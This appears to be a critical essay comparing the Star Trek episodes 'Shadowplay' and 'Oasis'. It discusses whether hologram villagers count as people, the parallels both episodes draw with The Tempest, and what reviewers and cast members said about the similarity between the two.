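The particles fill a single valley that contains a village. Colyus, the village's protector, arrests the two strangers because 22 of his neighbours have disappeared, but he soon believes they were not involved and accepts Odo's offer to help. The latest to vanish is Anetra, whose elderly father, Rurigan, insists that nobody will ever find her, although the villagers have not searched outside the valley. Anetra's ten-year-old daughter, Taya, tells Odo that no one ever leaves.

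Taya leads Odo and Dax to the farthest place she has ever been. A little beyond it, a scanner Dax borrowed from the village disappears from her hand. Taya follows them with a branch of berries, and her arm disappears up to the elbow, then reappears when she pulls it back.

Dax realises that a machine in the village square is projecting the whole village, including the people. One of its parts is breaking down, which is why the villagers are disappearing. She has to turn the machine off to repair it, and everything in the valley vanishes except Rurigan, who is flesh and blood. He tells them that he left his home planet, Yadera Prime, after an empire called the Dominion took it over, and that he has lived among his holograms for nearly thirty years.

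### Odo's case for the villagers

Before Dax turns off the machine, she and Odo tell the villagers that they are holograms. She warns them that she might not be able to bring them back, but that the whole village will disappear if she does nothing. Taya begs her grandfather to let Dax try, everyone looks to Rurigan, and he agrees. The villagers get to discuss the shutdown first, whereas Liana pulls the chips in "Oasis" without asking the crew, though she does so during a gunfight.

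After the village disappears, Rurigan thinks his life there is over and asks Dax and Odo to take him back to Yadera Prime. Odo asks what will happen to Taya. Rurigan answers that she is an illusion he created and only seems to think and feel.

Odo replies that Taya would say she was real, which is no better evidence than the behaviour of Ezral's crew. His stronger point is that Taya is a combination of her parents, as a living child is. Rurigan made the village, but he did not design her the way Ezral designed his replica of Maya. Her behaviour can therefore surprise him, though that doesn't prove she has experiences either.

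Odo then points out that Rurigan comforts Taya when she is sad, and asks, "Why should it matter to you if a hologram cries?" Rurigan says, "Because I love her." This persuades Rurigan, but it shows only that Taya matters to him. DeCandido, who reviewed "Shadowplay" in 2013, admired the speech and took it to mean that "all that matters" is whether someone else loves and cares for a being. On that view, a villager whom nobody loved would have no claim to be switched back on. If Odo is right that Taya thinks and feels, such a villager would have a claim too.

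Odo can't prove that the villagers are people, but he has a good case for restoring the village anyway. Repairing the machine would at worst waste some of Dax's work, while leaving it off would mean losing a whole village of people if Rurigan is wrong.

Dax supports Odo. In a 2013 review, the m0vie blog praised the episode for making the villagers' standing "such a non-issue" for them, and said any other moral would have been a little hypocritical from Odo, who is not flesh and blood himself.

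Dax repairs the machine and all the missing villagers return, including Taya's mother. At Rurigan's request, the visitors do not tell the others that he is different. When Colyus wonders who created the village, Odo says only that whoever it was "did a fine job". The secret spares Rurigan from living among neighbours who know he made their world, but it may make the machine harder to maintain. DeCandido blames the breakdown on poor maintenance, and Rurigan, who probably knows the machine best, is dying. At least the villagers now know that they depend on it.

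### How the two episodes differ

| | "Shadowplay" | "Oasis" |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the truth at the start | Only Rurigan | Ezral, Liana and, it seems, the holograms |
| Whom the holograms copy | Unclear for the oldest villagers; Taya copies nobody | Ezral's dead wife and shipmates |
| Who argues that they matter for their own sake | Odo, supported by Dax | Nobody |
| Whose childhood is at stake | Taya's, and she is a hologram | Liana's, and she is alive and already grown up |
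| What happens to the simulation | Dax restores it and Rurigan stays | Liana shuts it down; it probably runs again for the repairs, but Ezral agrees to go home |

Bernd Schneider of Ex Astris Scientia wrote that the conclusion of "Oasis" was "exactly the same" as that of "Shadowplay", but it is closer to the reverse. In "Shadowplay", Odo persuades Rurigan to stay when he wants to go home. Ezral, in "Oasis", wants to stay, and Tucker persuades him to go home.

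Liana is the main reason for the difference. Restoring Rurigan's village deprives no living person of anything, since he is the only one there, he is near the end of his life and he has been happy. Restoring Ezral's crew and carrying on as before would keep Liana in the wreck. Someone could therefore agree with Odo that Taya should be switched back on and with Tucker that Liana should be free to leave.

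A commenter on the m0vie blog's review of "Oasis" found the episode darker than "Shadowplay" because Odo let the old man keep his fantasy and Tucker would not. But Rurigan had already offered to give up his fantasy, and Odo asked him to go back to it for the sake of Taya and her neighbours.

The two visitors also make different friends. Odo spends his time with a frightened hologram who misses her mother, and he pleads for her. Tucker spends his with Liana, while the holograms give him repair work and then hold him at gunpoint, so it isn't surprising that he pleads only for Liana.

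The holograms' knowledge affects how easy it is to sympathise with them. Colyus doesn't know that he is a hologram, so his worry about his missing neighbours is sincere. Ezral's crew first lie about the crash, which makes everything else they do look like part of the deception.

Ezral's holograms also copy particular people who died, so giving them up can look like a step towards accepting those deaths. Rurigan may have no such deaths to accept. The m0vie blog found no indication that his family had died, and he speaks of losing a way of life. Colyus most likely became protector inside the simulation, although TrekCore's *Episode Trivia* suggests he might be based on a real protector. It also dates his appointment to the early 2360s, some twenty years after Rurigan must have settled in the valley.

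Rurigan has watched the people of his village marry, have children and grow old. Taya's father died when she was four, and nobody brought him back, whereas Ezral brought back his wife and friends. Leaving the simulation therefore makes more sense as an ending for Ezral's story than for Rurigan's.

"Shadowplay" originally had a much more frightening premise. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes*, the writer, Robert Hewitt Wolfe, planned to trap Dax and the engineer Miles O'Brien in a virtual-reality prison. They would escape, discover that they were still inside and escape again, and O'Brien would never be sure that he was home. The producer Ira Steven Behr called the filmed idea, of a man creating a world for himself, "quite sweet".

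### "We did this one"

Auberjonois, who plays Odo in "Shadowplay" and Ezral in "Oasis", pointed out the resemblance during filming. In the StarTrek.com interview *Catching Up With DS9’s Rene Auberjonois, Part 2*, he recalled having lunch with Scott Bakula, who plays Archer, two or three days into the shoot. Bakula said he liked the script. "Yeah, we did this one in season three," Auberjonois replied, to Bakula's surprise. "Shadowplay" is actually the sixteenth episode of season two. Auberjonois told the interviewer that he hadn't really meant it as a putdown, because themes recur when writers have been producing stories for that many years.

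The story is older than *Deep Space Nine*'s version. Auberjonois told Green in 2002 that Ezral was "kind of a Prospero character", with Liana as his Miranda. In Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, Prospero is an exiled duke and magician who has brought up his daughter, Miranda, on an island where spirits serve him. A ship arrives, she falls in love with a young man from it, and Prospero gives up his magic to go home. Liana, the holograms and Tucker fit these roles easily. But Prospero wants to go home and raises the storm that brings the ship to him. Ezral hides from visitors, and Liana takes the holograms away before he is ready to part with them.

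ScoopMe!'s reviewer counted "Shadowplay" as another version of *The Tempest*. The comparison is looser than it is for "Oasis", because Rurigan has no living daughter and never leaves his village.

The same reviewer and Green both mention "Requiem for Methuselah", from the original *Star Trek*. In it, Captain Kirk meets Flint, a man far older than he seems, who lives on a private planet with a young woman called Rayna. Kirk falls in love with her, then learns that she is an android whom Flint built to be his companion. Green thinks Flint and Ezral both claim to protect a young woman while using her to meet their own emotional needs. Ezral is easier to forgive, since he made his companions but not his daughter, and he had saved her life. The resemblance makes it a small surprise that Liana is real, and Halloween Jack, a commenter on MetaFilter's FanFare, was glad that she did not turn out to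 be an illusion too.

### Whether the repetition matters

Schneider gave "Oasis" 1 out of 10, called it the "most blatant case of plot recycling" in the series so far and put its originality at zero. The score also reflects his other complaints. He wrote that nothing significant happens in the first ten minutes and that the Kantare holograms are better than any that humans will have 220 years later.

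Other critics were kinder to "Oasis". Caillan's round-up reports a C plus from Keckler at Television Without Pity and 7.5 out of 10 from monkee. TrekToday readers gave the episode an average of 6.8 out of 10. Jamahl Epsicokhan gave it two and a half stars on Jammer's Reviews, and TrekToday's *Shadowplay* lists the same score from him, out of four, for the earlier episode.

DeCandido gave "Shadowplay" 8 out of 10 and "Oasis" 6. In his review of "Oasis", he says its lack of originality doesn't bother him because execution matters far more. He points out that Shakespeare mostly retold history or familiar stories. He admits that *The Tempest* is one of the few exceptions, which makes it an awkward example, but the principle is sound and his scores are consistent with it. He thought "Shadowplay" was better made, with three plots that all centered on deception and a friendship between Odo and Taya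 that grew naturally.

One of his readers, Brandon H, wanted a retelling to add something new, though he made some allowance for "Oasis" because *Deep Space Nine* was not yet on DVD in 2002. "Oasis" does add a living daughter, Liana, who has grown up inside the simulation. But the script drops Odo's question about the holograms and gives Liana little to say about her own future. The borrowed premise would have been easier to excuse if the writers had done more with her.

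Brannon Braga, who co-wrote the story, seems to have come to dislike the episode. He called it a "terrible episode" in a 2012 documentary for the Blu-ray release, according to notes from Memory Alpha that a user copied into the FanFare discussion. The notes do not give his reasons.

### Ezral as an old fan

The m0vie blog's 2015 review makes the most generous case for the repetition. It reads Ezral as an old *Star Trek* fan who is afraid of the new series. He has surrounded himself with copies of characters he loved, and he wants his daughter to love them too. Archer's ship offers something new, and by the end Ezral is willing to try it.

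Some of the evidence is on screen. Auberjonois wears little make-up, so viewers could recognise a former star of *Deep Space Nine*. The camera keeps returning to him at the first meeting even though Kuulan does most of the talking. The Kantare, with a few scales on their foreheads and multicoloured cloth jumpsuits, look like aliens from the older shows. Ezral has been stranded for 22 years, and by the review's count, the first season of *Enterprise* is the 22nd season of televised *Star Trek* since the franchise returned in the 1980s. His dialogue also fits, especially when he talks about being afraid of change and compliments Archer on a "beautiful ship". Many fans had disliked the ship's design.

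These details make the interpretation enjoyable, but they are weak evidence of what the makers intended. The review argues that a staff so familiar with *Star Trek* must have noticed the likeness to "Shadowplay", and Braga said that he had been "very aware" of *Deep Space Nine*. That is plausible, but people can knowingly reuse a plot without meaning it as a comment on their audience. Auberjonois's account of his casting is evidence against such an intention, since the producers wanted someone like the actor himself and specifically not like Odo. Bakula, the leading man, had apparently not been told of any planned tribute.

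The message to stop fearing change would also have been odd for this audience. Schneider and several of DeCandido's readers complained that "Oasis" was too much like the old shows. One reader, Will, said recycled ideas were a big reason he had stopped watching *Enterprise*.

If Ezral's crew stand for well-loved fictional characters, Rurigan's villagers could too. "Shadowplay" would then give an old fan the opposite advice from "Oasis", because Odo tells Rurigan that his love for Taya is a reason to go back to her.
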